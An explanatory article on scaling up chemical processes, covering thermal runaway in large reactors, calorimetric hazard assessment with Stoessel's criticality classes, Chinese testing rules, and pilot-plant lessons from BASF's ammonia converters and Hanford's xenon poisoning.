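Unstirred material loses heat more slowly than stirred material because heat from the middle has to conduct slowly outwards. ESCIS calculates what happens to a solid that starts at 75 °C, in surroundings at the same temperature, and generates heat at 0.1 watts per kilogram. Half a kilogram warms by 0.5 °C and 50 kilograms by 13 °C, but five tonnes run away after 64 hours.

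One plant had to leave 2,600 kilograms of a melted intermediate product unstirred in a heated reactor over a weekend. Laboratory work had shown that about 1% of it would decompose each day at 90 °C, and the staff accepted that loss. The reactor burst on Sunday evening. The laboratory figure was correct for a sample held at 90 °C, but nothing kept the reactor's contents at that temperature.

### Stirring and unreacted material

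Stirring also affects how well the wall removes heat. In ESCIS's example of a steel reactor filled with sulfuric acid, halving the stirrer speed reduces *k* from 590 to 420. Larger vessels take longer to mix. Laboratory chemists usually add an ingredient to the surface of the stirred liquid, which works well in a flask. Laird warns that in a large vessel this can leave the ingredient poorly mixed, and he recommends adding it through a pipe that delivers it close to the tip of the stirrer.

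Poor mixing can also make a temperature reading misleading. ESCIS describes a reactor in which somebody had accidentally set the stirrer too high to touch the liquid at the start of a batch. The cold, heavy ingredient sank and the other floated. The thermometer was accurate, but it measured only the cold layer, where nothing was happening, so the control system turned the steam heating fully on. As more liquid went in, it reached the stirrer, which mixed the hot layers, and the reactor burst.

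Unreacted material can also build up in a well-mixed tank if an operator adds an ingredient faster than the reaction uses it. Chemists call this accumulation, and it determines how far the temperature can rise if the cooling fails and the operator stops the feed at once:

temperature rise = fraction of the reaction still to come × rise for the whole reaction

The unreacted fraction is 1 if everything goes in at the start and 0 if each drop reacts on arrival. If the whole reaction could heat the mixture by 125 °C and 40% of it is still to come when the cooling fails, the temperature can rise by another 50 °C even if the operator has shut the feed valve.

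A low temperature can be dangerous because unreacted material accumulates. ESCIS modelled a reaction of a nitroaromatic compound with a potential temperature rise of 125 °C, assuming that cooling failed at the worst moment. At 90 °C the reaction was so slow that a lot of unreacted material had built up, and the heat from its reaction quickly set off a decomposition. At 190 °C little material had accumulated, but the decomposition was already fast enough to run away by itself. The best choice was 140 °C, which gave the operators the most time to act. An engineer who cautiously started at a low temperature and raised it in steps would have begun in a dangerous range.

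### Why no tank can copy the flask

Geometry prevents engineers from making the tank match the flask in every respect that matters. Laird gives the stirring power per unit of volume as proportional to *N*³*d*⁵/*V*, where *N* is the stirrer's rotation speed, *d* is its diameter and *V* is the volume. If the tank keeps the same shape, *d* grows with its linear size *L* and *V* grows with *L*³, so the power per litre grows with *N*³*L*². Mixing takes a roughly fixed number of stirrer turns. For a step from 1 litre to 10,000, where *L* grows 21.5 times, the choices are as follows.

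| What the engineer keeps the same | What changes in the tank |
|---|---|
| Stirrer speed, and so mixing time | Stirring power per litre rises 464 times |
| Stirring power per litre | Mixing takes about 7.7 times as long |
| Feed time | Each square metre of wall has to remove 21.5 times as much heat |
| Heat removed per square metre of wall | Feeding takes 21.5 times as long |

Mixing the tank as fast as the flask is impractical. If the flask's stirrer supplied 1 watt per litre, the tank's would have to supply 464, over twenty times the heat the imaginary reaction releases at 40 °C. Laird cites a recommendation to keep power per litre constant and accept slower mixing. Slower feeding also has a drawback, because it keeps the mixture at reaction temperature for longer and gives side reactions more time to spoil it.

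Laird suggests scaling down as well as up. Chemists can stir a flask as weakly and feed it as slowly as the tank will be, then check whether the product is worse. This brings the small test closer to conditions in the tank, but the flask still has far more wall area per litre to lose heat through, so chemists can't use its temperature to predict the tank's.

### Remedies and their limits

HSE advises companies to remove the hazard first where they can, for example by keeping less unreacted material in the vessel. Controls and alarms come next, and then measures that limit the damage from a runaway. HSE says companies rarely rely on that last group alone.

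The most common way to keep the amount of unreacted material low is to feed the ingredients in slowly. If the reaction keeps up with the feed, closing the feed valve stops the heat. The company has to know that the reaction keeps up, and the operators have to follow the procedure. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 runaway accidents, describes how MFG Chemical in Georgia went from a 30-gallon reactor to a 4,000-gallon one in 2004. The increase in size alone would cut the wall area per litre about fivefold. The company had added the ingredients in increments for the first two test batches, but the production procedure left this out, and the operators put everything in at once. Some reactions, including certain polymerizations and rearrangements, don't allow gradual feeding.

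A boiling solvent can remove heat that the tank wall can't. In ESCIS's example, a five-tonne batch producing 100 kilowatts boils off about 330 kilograms of methanol an hour, and a condenser of less than 5 square metres turns the vapour back into liquid. Stoessel, of the chemical company Ciba-Geigy, notes that engineers can make the condenser as large as they need, whatever the size of the tank. But a power cut may stop the condenser and the jacket together, and flammable vapour can then escape and form an explosive cloud. The reaction should also normally run close to the solvent's boiling point. If it runs far below, a runaway may already be so fast when boiling starts that the burst of vapour overpressurizes the vessel. A typical reaction evaporates about 0.1 kilograms of methanol per kilogram of mixture, but absorbing the heat of a violent decomposition would take 1.8 kilograms, more than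 the vessel holds.

Relief vents let pressure out before the vessel bursts. They work well when the escaping vapour cools the mixture, but a fast runaway makes the mixture foam. Gas can leave through a pipe at around 300 metres per second, while a mixture of gas and liquid moves at only a few, so a vent designed for gas may be far too small. ESCIS reports that reactors have exploded even with the manhole open. A loading error can also overwhelm a vent. In one accident in the Commission's bulletin, an operator apparently loaded 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient instead of 20, the safety valve couldn't relieve the pressure, and three people died.

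Operators can also quench a reaction by adding cold water, ice or a chemical that stops it, or by emptying the reactor into a tank of water. They need enough free space in the vessel and a way to mix the contents if the stirrer has stopped. Bubbling nitrogen through the bottom outlet can help with mixing, though ESCIS advises testing this in the real equipment beforehand. Emptying the reactor is generally slower and less reliable than diluting its contents. All these measures take time, and operators may have only minutes once a temperature rise becomes obvious, even if it has been building for hours.

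Continuous flow avoids the big tank. The ingredients react while moving through a narrow tube. The tube's wall area per unit of volume is 4 divided by its diameter, so a tube 1 centimetre wide has 0.4 square metres per litre, ten times as much as Laird's half-litre reactor. To make more, the company can run the tube for longer or add identical tubes. Neither changes the heat balance inside, so the small test represents production.

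The reaction has to be fast enough to finish in the tube, or unreacted material collects in the storage tank downstream and the hazard moves there. Hot spots can form near the inlet, where the ingredients are most concentrated. The cooling calculation also holds only if the liquid keeps moving. ESCIS describes a case where a control valve became blocked in a heated pipe carrying evaporator residue at over 250 °C. The pump kept running and warmed the trapped liquid until it began to decompose and the pipe burst.

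## Calorimetry: measuring the worst case before scaling up

Flight crews approach flutter in small steps because reaching it can destroy the aircraft. Chemists can let a gram of their mixture run away inside a steel cell and risk only the cell, so they can find the dangerous conditions before moving to a larger vessel. They do this by calorimetry, measuring how much heat a reaction gives off, how fast, and at what temperatures.

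In a 2020 lecture, Stoessel, formerly of Ciba-Geigy, described a process in which operators were to feed an ingredient gradually into a reactor at 30 °C. The company needed to know what would happen if all of it went in at once. The test used a calorimeter that takes samples of 0.1 to 1 gram. The reaction released 290 kilojoules per kilogram, enough to heat an uncooled batch to 200 °C. On further heating, the sample decomposed and the pressure rose explosively. The decomposition released another 725 kilojoules per kilogram, which would heat the batch to 626 °C.

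A large tank loses so little heat per litre that its worst case is no cooling at all. A calorimeter can imitate that case by keeping the sample's surroundings as hot as the sample, so that almost no heat flows out, a condition chemists call adiabatic. Singh and Lambert, in *Scale up of Hazardous Chemistry with thermal runaway potential*, say that less than 100 millilitres is enough to simulate a runaway accident. They work for a calorimeter manufacturer, so they have an interest in the claim, but Stoessel's test also used a small sample, no more than a gram.

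### From heat released to time available

The adiabatic temperature rise is how much a reaction would heat its own mixture if no heat escaped. It equals the heat released per kilogram, *Q*, divided by the heat capacity, *c*, which is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree:

Δ*T*ad = *Q*/*c*

Suppose a reaction releases 300 kJ/kg and the mixture has a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K). The temperature rise is then 150 K. Stoessel rates a rise below 50 K as low severity if no pressure builds up, and a rise above 200 K as high severity.

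A calculation can sometimes replace a test. In *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, Salim and Sharratt (2019) use one to rate the thermal risk of a hydrogenation in very dilute solution at 30 °C as low. Similar reactions release about 200 kJ per mole, which could warm this mixture by only 6 °C.

Adding the rise from accumulated, unreacted material to the process temperature gives the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR), which the wanted reaction alone would reach if the cooling failed:

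MTSR = process temperature + unreacted fraction × Δ*T*ad

If the reaction above runs at 80 °C and 40% of the reactant has accumulated, the MTSR is 80 + 0.4 × 150 = 140 °C. The accumulated fraction changes during a batch, so chemists calculate the MTSR for the moment when a cooling failure would do the most harm.

The next question is whether the mixture would decompose at 140 °C, and how soon. The time to maximum rate is how long an uncooled decomposition takes to reach its fastest rate from a given starting temperature. If the mixture gives off *q* watts per kilogram at absolute temperature *T*, then approximately

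time to maximum rate = *cRT*²/(*qE*)

where *R* is the gas constant and *E* the activation energy. The mixture starts by warming at a rate of *q*/*c*, and *RT*²/*E* is the temperature difference in Semenov's criterion. The formula therefore gives the time the mixture would need to warm by that difference, often 10 to 15 °C, if it kept its initial rate.

TD24 is the starting temperature at which this time is 24 hours. Suppose our mixture's decomposition has an activation energy of 100 kJ per mole and gives off 0.31 watts per kilogram at 130 °C. At first the mixture warms by only about 0.56 °C an hour. Dividing Semenov's difference, 13.5 °C, by this rate gives 24 hours, so TD24 is 130 °C.

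Stoessel rates a runaway as improbable if operators have at least 24 hours to restore cooling or take other measures, and highly probable if they have 8 hours or less. These limits are judgements about how quickly people can respond, so a remote store that nobody checks for weeks needs a longer one.

### What each instrument measures

Chemists usually begin with a differential scanning calorimeter. It heats a few milligrams of sample next to a reference and records the difference in heat flow needed to keep the two at the same temperature. A decomposition appears as a peak, and the area under the peak gives the energy released. The test uses so little material that chemists can try raw ingredients, intermediates and residues as well as the final mixture. In one exercise, Salim and Sharratt use data from two reactants that were mixed cold in a gold-plated steel cell and then heated. This single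 run gives the energy of both the reaction and the decomposition. The cell has to withstand pressure, because evaporation from an open one would absorb heat and hide part of the peak.

This instrument doesn't stir the sample and can't imitate gradual feeding. For that, chemists use a reaction calorimeter, a small jacketed reactor holding about 0.3 to 2 kilograms. They run the intended process in it and measure the heat flowing out, to within about 0.1 watts per litre according to *Scale up heat transfer based on reaction calorimetry*. Comparing the heat with the feed shows how much unreacted material has accumulated. If all the reactant has gone in but only 60% of the expected heat has come out, 40% is still unreacted. But a reaction calorimeter normally stays near the process temperature, so a good run at 80 °C gives no information about a decomposition at 140 °C.

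An accelerating rate calorimeter follows a runaway reaction from its beginning. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Assessing Thermal Stability of Materials* (2022) describes the procedure, which is a stepwise test. The instrument warms the sample a little, waits for the temperature to settle, and checks for self-heating. In ASTM's example, each step is 5 °C, the wait is 15 minutes, and the threshold for self-heating is a rise faster than 0.02 °C per minute. The instrument repeats these steps until it detects self-heating. It then heats the surroundings as fast as the sample is heating itself, and records temperature and pressure until the reaction has finished.

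The sample is only a few grams, and its container has to be strong enough to hold the pressure. A strong container is heavy and absorbs much of the heat. Chemists correct for this with the thermal inertia factor, φ (phi):

φ = (*m*ₛ*c*ₛ + *m*ᵦ*c*ᵦ)/(*m*ₛ*c*ₛ)

Here *m* is mass, *c* is heat capacity, and the subscripts s and b stand for the sample and its container. Suppose 5 grams of our mixture react in a 20-gram steel container with a heat capacity of 0.5 J/(g K). Sample and container each need 10 joules to warm by one degree, so φ is 2. The instrument records a rise of 75 °C, and multiplying by φ gives the true rise, 150 °C. Chemists also divide the measured time to maximum rate by φ, because the container slows the runaway.

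The correction doesn't account for reactions that begin only above the highest temperature reached in the test. A test that started at 80 °C would end at 155 °C, whereas an uncooled production batch could reach 230 °C. If a second decomposition begins at 180 °C, it would not occur in the test, and doubling the measured rise would not reveal it. ASTM warns that the chemistry itself may differ when φ in the test is far from φ in the plant, which is usually close to 1.

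Engineers who design relief vents therefore prefer cells with thin walls. A thin wall can't hold much pressure, so the instrument surrounds the cell with gas and keeps it at the same pressure as the inside. *Vent Sizing Package 2 (VSP2) Calorimetry*, a guide from the testing company DEKRA, gives φ as 1.05 to 1.10 for a stirred cell of this kind holding 80 to 120 millilitres, compared with 1.5 to 5.0 for an accelerating rate calorimeter. Zhao (2014) points out in *Beyond Phi Factor* that, even for a thin-walled cell, the φ correction leaves out the heat that goes into vaporizing liquid. In a case study with the cell 60% full, the measured heat of reaction was 7% too low.

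Another approach is to keep the heavy container and model how it behaves. Moschen (2025), in *Modelling of a high phi-factor calorimeter for safety analysis*, built a computer model of a 125-millilitre steel vessel that can withstand 300 bar, using the polymerization of vinyl acetate as the test case. A good model could reconstruct how fast the sample would have heated itself without the steel, but only for reactions that took place in the vessel.

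### Stoessel's five classes

Before 1992, according to Stoessel, a typical safety report might state that a decomposition with an energy of 500 joules per gram released 10 watts per kilogram at 150 °C. A plant manager could hardly tell from this whether the process was dangerous. After three incidents that year, Stoessel worked on a simpler way to describe such hazards. In his version, the same decomposition can raise the temperature by 250 °C and, starting from 150 °C, leads to a severe explosion within an hour.

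His criticality classes compare four temperatures: the process temperature, the MTSR, TD24 and the maximum temperature for technical reasons (MTT). The MTT is the boiling point in an open vessel and, in a closed one, the temperature at which the pressure reaches the setting of the relief valve or another protection system.

| Class | Temperatures from lowest to highest | What happens if cooling fails |
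|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process, MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The batch stays below both its technical limit and TD24 |
| 2 | Process, MTSR, TD24, MTT | The same, but if the batch stays hot for long it can decompose before it boils |
| 3 | Process, MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The batch reaches its technical limit but should not decompose |
| 4 | Process, MTT, TD24, MTSR | The batch reaches its technical limit, and may decompose if boiling or venting fails to hold it there |
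| 5 | Process, TD24, MTSR, MTT | The batch starts to decompose before boiling or venting can help |

Classes 1 and 2 need no special measures as long as nobody leaves the batch hot for long. Classes 3 and 4 need a technical safeguard, such as a condenser or a relief valve. For class 5, the company should redesign the process or, if it can't, provide emergency measures such as flooding the batch with cold liquid.

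The imaginary process runs at 80 °C, and its reaction mixture boils at 160 °C. Its MTSR of 140 °C is above its TD24 of 130 °C but below the boiling point, which puts it in class 5. The company could feed the reactant more slowly to give it more time to react. If this cuts accumulation to 20%, the MTSR falls to 80 + 0.2 × 150 = 110 °C, and the process moves to class 2. The last column of the table below uses the decomposition's assumed activation energy of 100 kJ per mole.

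| Accumulation | MTSR | Class | Time to maximum rate from the MTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 140 °C | 5 | About 12 hours |
| 33% | 130 °C | Boundary | 24 hours |
| 20% | 110 °C | 2 | About 100 hours |

The chemicals, the reactor and the process temperature are the same in every row. The company has moved the process out of danger by changing the feed rate, and can check the result with another run in the reaction calorimeter. The classes also change abruptly. A batch with 34% accumulation is in class 5 and one with 32% is in class 2, though operators would have nearly the same time to act. An engineer should therefore consider how far apart the temperatures are as well as their order.

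Class 3 requires more calculation. Stoessel's example is a 2,500-kilogram batch in acetone at 40 °C, with up to 30% accumulation. The MTSR is 81 °C, far enough below the TD24 of 130 °C that the batch is in no danger of decomposing, but above acetone's boiling point of 56 °C. If the cooling failed, the boiling batch would produce 200 kilowatts of heat, less than the 250 its condenser could remove. Without the condenser, about 200 kilograms of acetone would escape as vapour, enough to make nearly 6,000 cubic metres of air flammable.

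In the class 5 process from Stoessel's lecture, all of the feed might go in at once, and TD24 was 90 °C. A relief valve set to 4 bar would open only at 125 °C, when decomposition might already have begun. A valve set to 0.5 bar would open at 79 °C, when the batch would be producing about half as much heat. Stoessel recommended the lowest practical setting and a device to limit the feed rate.

*Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (Stoessel, Nanchen and Tran-Van, 2025) extends the classes to drying, distillation and storage, where no reaction should take place. The danger there comes from the heating system, so its highest possible temperature replaces the MTSR. In one example, a dryer holds a product at 50 °C for 12 hours. The product is stable up to 110 °C, but the steam that heats the dryer can reach 160 °C, which puts the process in class 5. Heating with hot water instead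 moves it to class 2.

They also adjust the 24-hour limit for long operations, using the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is four times the length of the operation. Drums stored in a warehouse for two months need a time to maximum rate of 240 days, which gave a limit of 60 °C for one solution in toluene. The warehouse might reach 50 °C in summer, so the drums were in class 2.

### Where the measurements mislead

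The onset temperature reported for a decomposition is the temperature at which the instrument first detects it. People often take this to be where the decomposition begins, but most decompositions have no such point, because they slow down as the temperature falls but don't stop. ASTM states that the onset temperature "is not a fundamental property of a substance". Using the sensitivities that Salim and Sharratt list, we can calculate the temperatures at which three instruments would first detect the imaginary decomposition, which has a TD24 of 130 °C. The third, a thermal activity monitor, detects very small heat flows.

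| Instrument | Smallest heat release it detects | Apparent onset |
|---|---|---|
| Differential scanning calorimeter | 2 to 10 watts per kilogram | 157 to 183 °C |
| Accelerating rate calorimeter | 0.5 watts per kilogram | 136 °C |
| Thermal activity monitor | 0.01 watts per kilogram | 88 °C |

A company that screened the mixture with only the first instrument might conclude that 140 °C was safe, even though an uncooled batch at that temperature would run away in about 12 hours. The energy measured in the screening test would still be useful, but the onset temperature would need a large correction.

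In July 1976, a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, relied on an onset temperature that was far too high. The known decomposition of its reaction mixture began at about 280 °C, but Salim and Sharratt describe two slower decompositions, then unknown, that began at about 185 °C and 255 °C. Staff interrupted a batch for the weekend, shutting off the steam and the stirrer. Heat left in the reactor's jacket warmed the top layer of liquid next to the wall to about 180 °C. Seven hours later, the mixture had reached 230 °C and the reaction ran away. The relief system released about 6 tonnes of material containing about a kilogram of highly toxic dioxin.

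Even a sensitive instrument's readings can be misleading when a decomposition is autocatalytic. The reaction produces a substance that speeds it up, so the mixture can give off little heat for hours at a constant temperature and then react violently. The formula for the time to maximum rate assumes that only rising temperature speeds up the reaction. If our mixture gave off just 0.01 watts per kilogram at 130 °C, the formula would predict a runaway in about a month. But if the catalyst increased the rate tenfold every five hours, the mixture would run away within about 15 hours.

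Chemists can look for autocatalytic decomposition by holding samples at a constant temperature. An ordinary decomposition is fastest at the start and then fades, whereas an autocatalytic one peaks later. The material's history also matters, because a batch that has already spent a day in a hot tank may contain some of the catalyst. Testing a fresh laboratory sample would then overestimate the batch's time to that peak.

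The sample may differ from the plant's material in other ways. Five milligrams is a billionth of a five-tonne batch, and if the batch has separate layers or suspended solids, the sample may not contain them in the same proportions. ASTM cautions that such mixtures may not give meaningful results, and that heat may move too slowly through solids for reliable measurements. The plant's material may also contain rust or residue from an earlier batch, which can speed up decomposition. ASTM's guide says that data from these tests "seldom, if ever, directly simulate" processing, storage and shipping, though chemists can use them for predictions after suitable scaling.

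The classes can miss hazards from gas. In *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student project at Purdue University, Prach and Zhao note that the scheme accounts for pressure only through the MTT. If a reaction gives off gas, the vessel can reach its pressure limit well below the boiling point, so an engineer who used the boiling point as the MTT might choose the wrong class. The mixture in Stoessel's lecture produced 50 litres of gas per kilogram when it decomposed, so a five-tonne batch would produce 250 cubic metres. Prach and Zhao also cite criticism that the classes suit single reactions better than processes in which one reaction sets off another. They describe a later version with seven classes that considers the final temperature.

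A company's measurements can also be correct but cover the wrong accident. The worked example assumes that operators feed the reactant slowly and that the feed stops when the cooling fails. If somebody added it all at once, accumulation would be 100% and the MTSR would be 230 °C, at which the decomposition would need only about six minutes. The mixture would boil at 160 °C on the way, which might stop the temperature rise if the condenser could handle the heat. A calorimeter run that followed the written procedure would show none of this, so somebody has to think of the mistake first, as the company in Stoessel's example did.

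### Checking predictions in a larger reactor

Few people have deliberately let a large reactor run away to check a prediction. Snee and Cusco did so at Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, using a 340-litre reactor and a control room 100 metres away, and reported the work in *Pilot-Scale Evaluation of the Inhibition of Exothermic Runaway* (2004). They polymerized styrene, a raw material for plastics, and when the temperature reached 120 °C, they injected a chemical that stops the reaction.

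The team first ran the reaction in an adiabatic calorimeter, where it heated itself from 77 °C to 260 °C. They fitted a simple equation to the early part of the runaway and added a term for heat lost through the reactor's jacket, which they estimated from cooling tests and earlier experiments. The equation agreed well with the early stages of a runaway in a one-litre batch. It also predicted that, because the large reactor had less wall area per litre, it would run away at a much lower jacket temperature than the small one. They set the jacket to 90 °C, close to the calculated limit.

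The reaction ran away in all three experiments, reaching 120 °C after 15 or 16 minutes. Just before the injection, the temperature was rising by 9 to 11 °C a minute, close to the 11 °C a minute measured in the calorimeter. The injection stopped the runaway each time.

The prediction was good enough to design the experiments, but it erred on the dangerous side. The large reactor got hotter than calculated because the team had overestimated the cooling by using a single value for heat transfer, although the mixture thickened as it polymerized. The calorimeter had measured heat production well, but the forecast was weak on cooling, which depended on the vessel.

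Mixing was harder still to predict. In the one-litre batch, with the stirrer off and the injection delayed until 130 °C, the chemical stayed near the end of the injection pipe and failed to stop the runaway. In the large reactor, an injection at 120 °C worked even though the stirrer had stopped moments earlier, partly because the liquid was still circulating. The team did not try to calculate that result beforehand. They also tested only one reaction, in a reactor much smaller than many used in production. They describe full-scale runaway tests as too hazardous, so for the largest vessels engineers have to rely on calculations that nobody has checked directly.

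### Rules that require testing

Some rules use calorimetry only to classify a substance. Under hazard classification rules from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, a manufacturer does not have to classify certain organic substances as explosives if their decomposition releases less than 500 joules per gram and begins below 500 °C. It may measure the energy with a suitable calorimeter. The classification determines how the substance is labelled, but a substance that releases little energy when it decomposes can still take part in a dangerous reaction.

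China has gone much further for fine chemicals, such as dyes, pesticides and drug ingredients, which companies often make in batches. A national standard, *Specification for safety risk assessment of fine chemical reactions* (2022), specifies what laboratories should test, how they should evaluate the results and what their reports should contain. Chinese assessments grade each process from 1 to 5 using the same four temperatures as Stoessel's classes.

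The pressure to carry out these assessments comes from inspectors, who since 2017 have been able to treat a fine-chemical plant without a required assessment as a major accident hazard. In August 2025, the Ministry of Emergency Management sought comment on a mandatory replacement, *Criteria for Determining Major Accident Potential* (2025), which addresses several of the weaknesses described above. A plant would also fail if its test conditions didn't match its operating conditions, if it hadn't tested the thermal stability of its materials, including those in distillation, or if it changed its ingredients or the order of adding them without a new assessment. Distillation equipment for nitro compounds would need emergency cooling if its heating medium could exceed the material's TD24. No more than two people could be present at a time in buildings with processes of grade 4 or 5.

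China's *Hazardous Chemicals Safety Law*, adopted in December 2025, requires developers to put any new process for hazardous chemicals through small-scale, pilot and industrial trials before industrial production. Companies must also reassess the risks when they change a process, its equipment or its raw materials. A developer that skips the trials faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if it doesn't correct the violation in time, and authorities can halt its operations in serious cases.

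Compulsory testing creates demand for laboratories, and a poor one can produce a falsely reassuring report. The China Chemical Safety Association therefore issued guidelines (2025) for judging the competence of assessment organisations. Wang (2025), writing for the association, reports that a certification body tried the guidelines on three organisations of different types and sizes in October 2024.

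## Pilot plants: what an intermediate scale reveals and what it misses

Calorimetry can reveal the risk of a runaway reaction, but a new plant can also fail slowly, as impurities build up, pipes clog, steel corrodes and catalysts stop working. Laboratory tests seldom reveal these problems, because chemists usually run a reaction for a few hours, in glass, with pure ingredients. Companies build pilot plants partly to find these problems while they are still cheap to fix.

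### What a pilot plant is for

Many plants separate unreacted material from the product and feed it back in. Any impurity that comes with it goes round again. Suppose each pass adds an amount *m* of impurity, and a fraction *p* of the impurity already in the loop escapes. After *n* passes the loop contains

impurity = *m*[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]/*p*

If 2% escapes on each pass, the loop holds about 9 times *m* after 10 passes and 32 times *m* after 50, and eventually levels off at 50 times *m*. A chemist who runs the reaction once with fresh ingredients sees only *m*. For this reason, in *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot*, Gertenbach and Cooper (2009) advise companies to include even a well-understood distillation in the pilot plant if its output goes back into the process. Both work for Hazen Research, which runs pilot plants commercially.

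Long runs also test the equipment. Deposits grow on the walls, gaskets lose their shape, and the process may leach impurities from ordinary metal that it would not leach from glass. Engineers can check whether the controls keep the plant steady when one unit disturbs the next, and future operators can practise starting and stopping the process and dealing with faults. The plant should also run on the raw material the factory will use. A microbe that ferments pure sugar well may do badly on sugar made from wood, because impurities in that sugar inhibit the microbe.

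Some equipment works worse when it is small. Solids that would flow through a factory's pipes can plug a pilot plant's narrow tubes and needle valves, so the pilot plant may have problems that the factory won't. One common way to wash solids is in a series of settling tanks. Hazen finds this so hard to do at pilot scale that it generally uses filters instead, and measures how the solids settle in separate bench tests. Those tests give engineers the figures they need to design the tanks, but nobody has run the tanks as part of the process.

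People use the term "pilot plant" loosely. Merrow (2024), in *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects*, reserves it for a small plant that contains the whole process, or nearly all of it. A process development unit contains only the few steps that use the new technology. A demonstration plant is much larger, often with some equipment of commercial size, and is built to show that the technology works and what it costs. A scale model copies a vessel's shape without its chemistry. Engineers might stir coloured water in a clear plastic tank to see how well it mixes, but this test gives no information about corrosion or impurities.

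### BASF's bursting ammonia reactors

In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber offered the German company BASF a way of making ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen. The reaction needs high temperature to go fast enough and high pressure to yield enough ammonia, but no industrial equipment could provide both. Bosch's Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), describes how his team at BASF built equipment that could.

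The team's laboratory converters worked well. Twenty-four of them ran day and night for years, mostly to test catalysts, and the number of tests eventually reached 20,000. Air cooled the pressure-bearing outer wall while the catalyst inside stayed hot.

The first larger converter was a steel tube with walls about 3 centimetres thick. The team heated it from outside, so the wall now had to withstand heat as well as pressure. They put it in a reinforced concrete chamber, far from where people worked. Two of these tubes had no recorded problems after three days, but each burst after 80 hours of operation. Haber had earlier tried a small production apparatus of his own, but it failed for other reasons after an hour or two, far too soon to reveal this problem.

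Bosch first suspected the nitrogen, which was known to form a brittle compound with iron, but chemical analysis found none in the damaged steel. He had started his career as a metallurgist, so he looked at the metal's structure under a microscope, which chemical engineers then rarely did. Steel gets its strength from carbon, and the carbon-rich crystals had disappeared from the inner wall. Hot hydrogen had entered the steel and combined with the carbon to form methane. The pressure of the trapped methane cracked the metal from within, and the damage spread outwards until the remaining undamaged steel was too thin to hold the gas.

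More careful temperature control only delayed the failure. The best catalysts needed at least 400 to 450 °C, and carbon steel lasted hours or days at those temperatures. The team tested other metals, but hydrogen either destroyed them or passed through them. Copper was ruined within 40 hours.

Bosch accepted that hydrogen would damage the steel and designed the converter so that the damage was harmless. A single wall had both held the pressure and kept the gas in. He replaced it with a thin lining of soft steel to keep the gas in and a strong steel jacket around the lining to hold the pressure. Hydrogen still seeped through the lining, but it escaped through grooves and small holes in the jacket before it could build up enough pressure to attack the outer steel. The lining turned brittle, but it could not expand and crack because the jacket pressed tightly against it. The first converter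 of this kind dates from March 1911.

Longer runs exposed another weakness. The jackets, still hot from the outside heating, eventually buckled and cracked, causing a series of heavy explosions. The concrete chambers contained them, but the repairs could have made the process uneconomic. The team moved the heating inside the converter, at first by burning some of the hydrogen there. Larger converters eventually needed no continuous heating because they kept their heat better, for the same geometric reason that a runaway is more likely in a large tank.

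The rest of the plant needed similar work. The early compressors ran for no more than half a day without stopping, but after years of redesign the large ones ran for six months. Because only a small part of the gas turned into ammonia on each pass, the plant recycled the rest, and argon and methane accumulated in the loop. Bosch says the leaks were just large enough to keep both gases at an acceptable level.

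BASF opened its first full-scale ammonia works at Oppau in 1913, after its intermediate converters had served their purpose as pilot plants. To be informative, the converters needed more than the right size. They had to expose a wall to hot hydrogen under pressure, as the factory would, and run for days, and the team needed a place where they could burst safely.

### Xenon at Hanford

During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built large reactors for the United States government at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. It also built their pilot plant, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which started up in November 1943.

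Operators trained on the X-10 reactor, which supplied irradiated uranium for chemists to test the process for extracting plutonium. X-10 also exposed a serious problem with the planned plutonium bomb. Physicists had been working with tiny samples of plutonium made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Plutonium from X-10 contained more of the isotope plutonium-240, because some of it had absorbed an extra neutron in the reactor. This isotope often splits spontaneously, which would have set off a gun-type bomb too early. In July 1944 the laboratory at Los Alamos gave up that design for plutonium.

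The pilot plant's reactor, X-10, was less like Hanford's. It used air for cooling, whereas the Hanford reactors used river water. X-10 was designed to run at 1 megawatt and was running at about 4 by the summer of 1944, while Hanford's B Reactor was to run at 250 megawatts.

In late September 1944 operators brought B Reactor up to 9 megawatts. Within hours it began to lose power. They withdrew the control rods to compensate, but the reactor shut down anyway. The next day it started up again, and when they raised the power, it fell again.

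The cause was xenon-135. A reactor works because each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, some of which split more nuclei. About 65 of every 1,000 fissions lead to a nucleus of xenon-135, mostly through iodine-135, which takes 6.6 hours to half decay into xenon. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than any other known nucleus. It disappears either by absorbing a neutron or by decaying, with a half-life of 9.1 hours. If λ is its decay rate, σ its tendency to absorb neutrons and φ the neutron flux (how many neutrons cross a square centimetre each second), then in a reactor running steadily

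neutrons lost per 1,000 fissions = 65 × σφ/(λ + σφ)

At low neutron flux, most of the xenon decays before it absorbs a neutron. Absorption becomes as fast as decay at a flux of about 8 trillion neutrons per square centimetre per second. The flux depends on the power produced per tonne of uranium, and a rough estimate for the two reactors gives the following losses.

| Reactor | Average flux | Neutrons lost to xenon per 1,000 fissions |
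|---|---|---|
| X-10 at 1 megawatt | 0.1 trillion | about 1 |
| X-10 at 4 megawatts | 0.3 trillion | about 2 |
| B Reactor at 250 megawatts | 4 trillion | about 22 |

A thousand fissions release roughly 2,400 neutrons, so even 22 is less than 1% of the total. But a reactor of this type, running on natural uranium, has very few neutrons to spare.

X-10 therefore contained the same poison, but operators could offset it by moving a control rod slightly, as they did for ordinary temperature changes. B Reactor's losses at 9 megawatts were probably not much greater than X-10's at 4. B Reactor shut down because the crew had loaded fewer than half of its fuel channels, not many more than it needed to run. Physicists at Argonne, near Chicago, found the effect in another small reactor once they knew to look for it. X-10's operators could probably have measured it too, but they could run the reactor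 without noticing it.

John Wheeler, a physicist advising DuPont, had worried in advance that some fission product might absorb neutrons. At Hanford, he and Enrico Fermi identified the product from the timing of the reactor's failures and recoveries.

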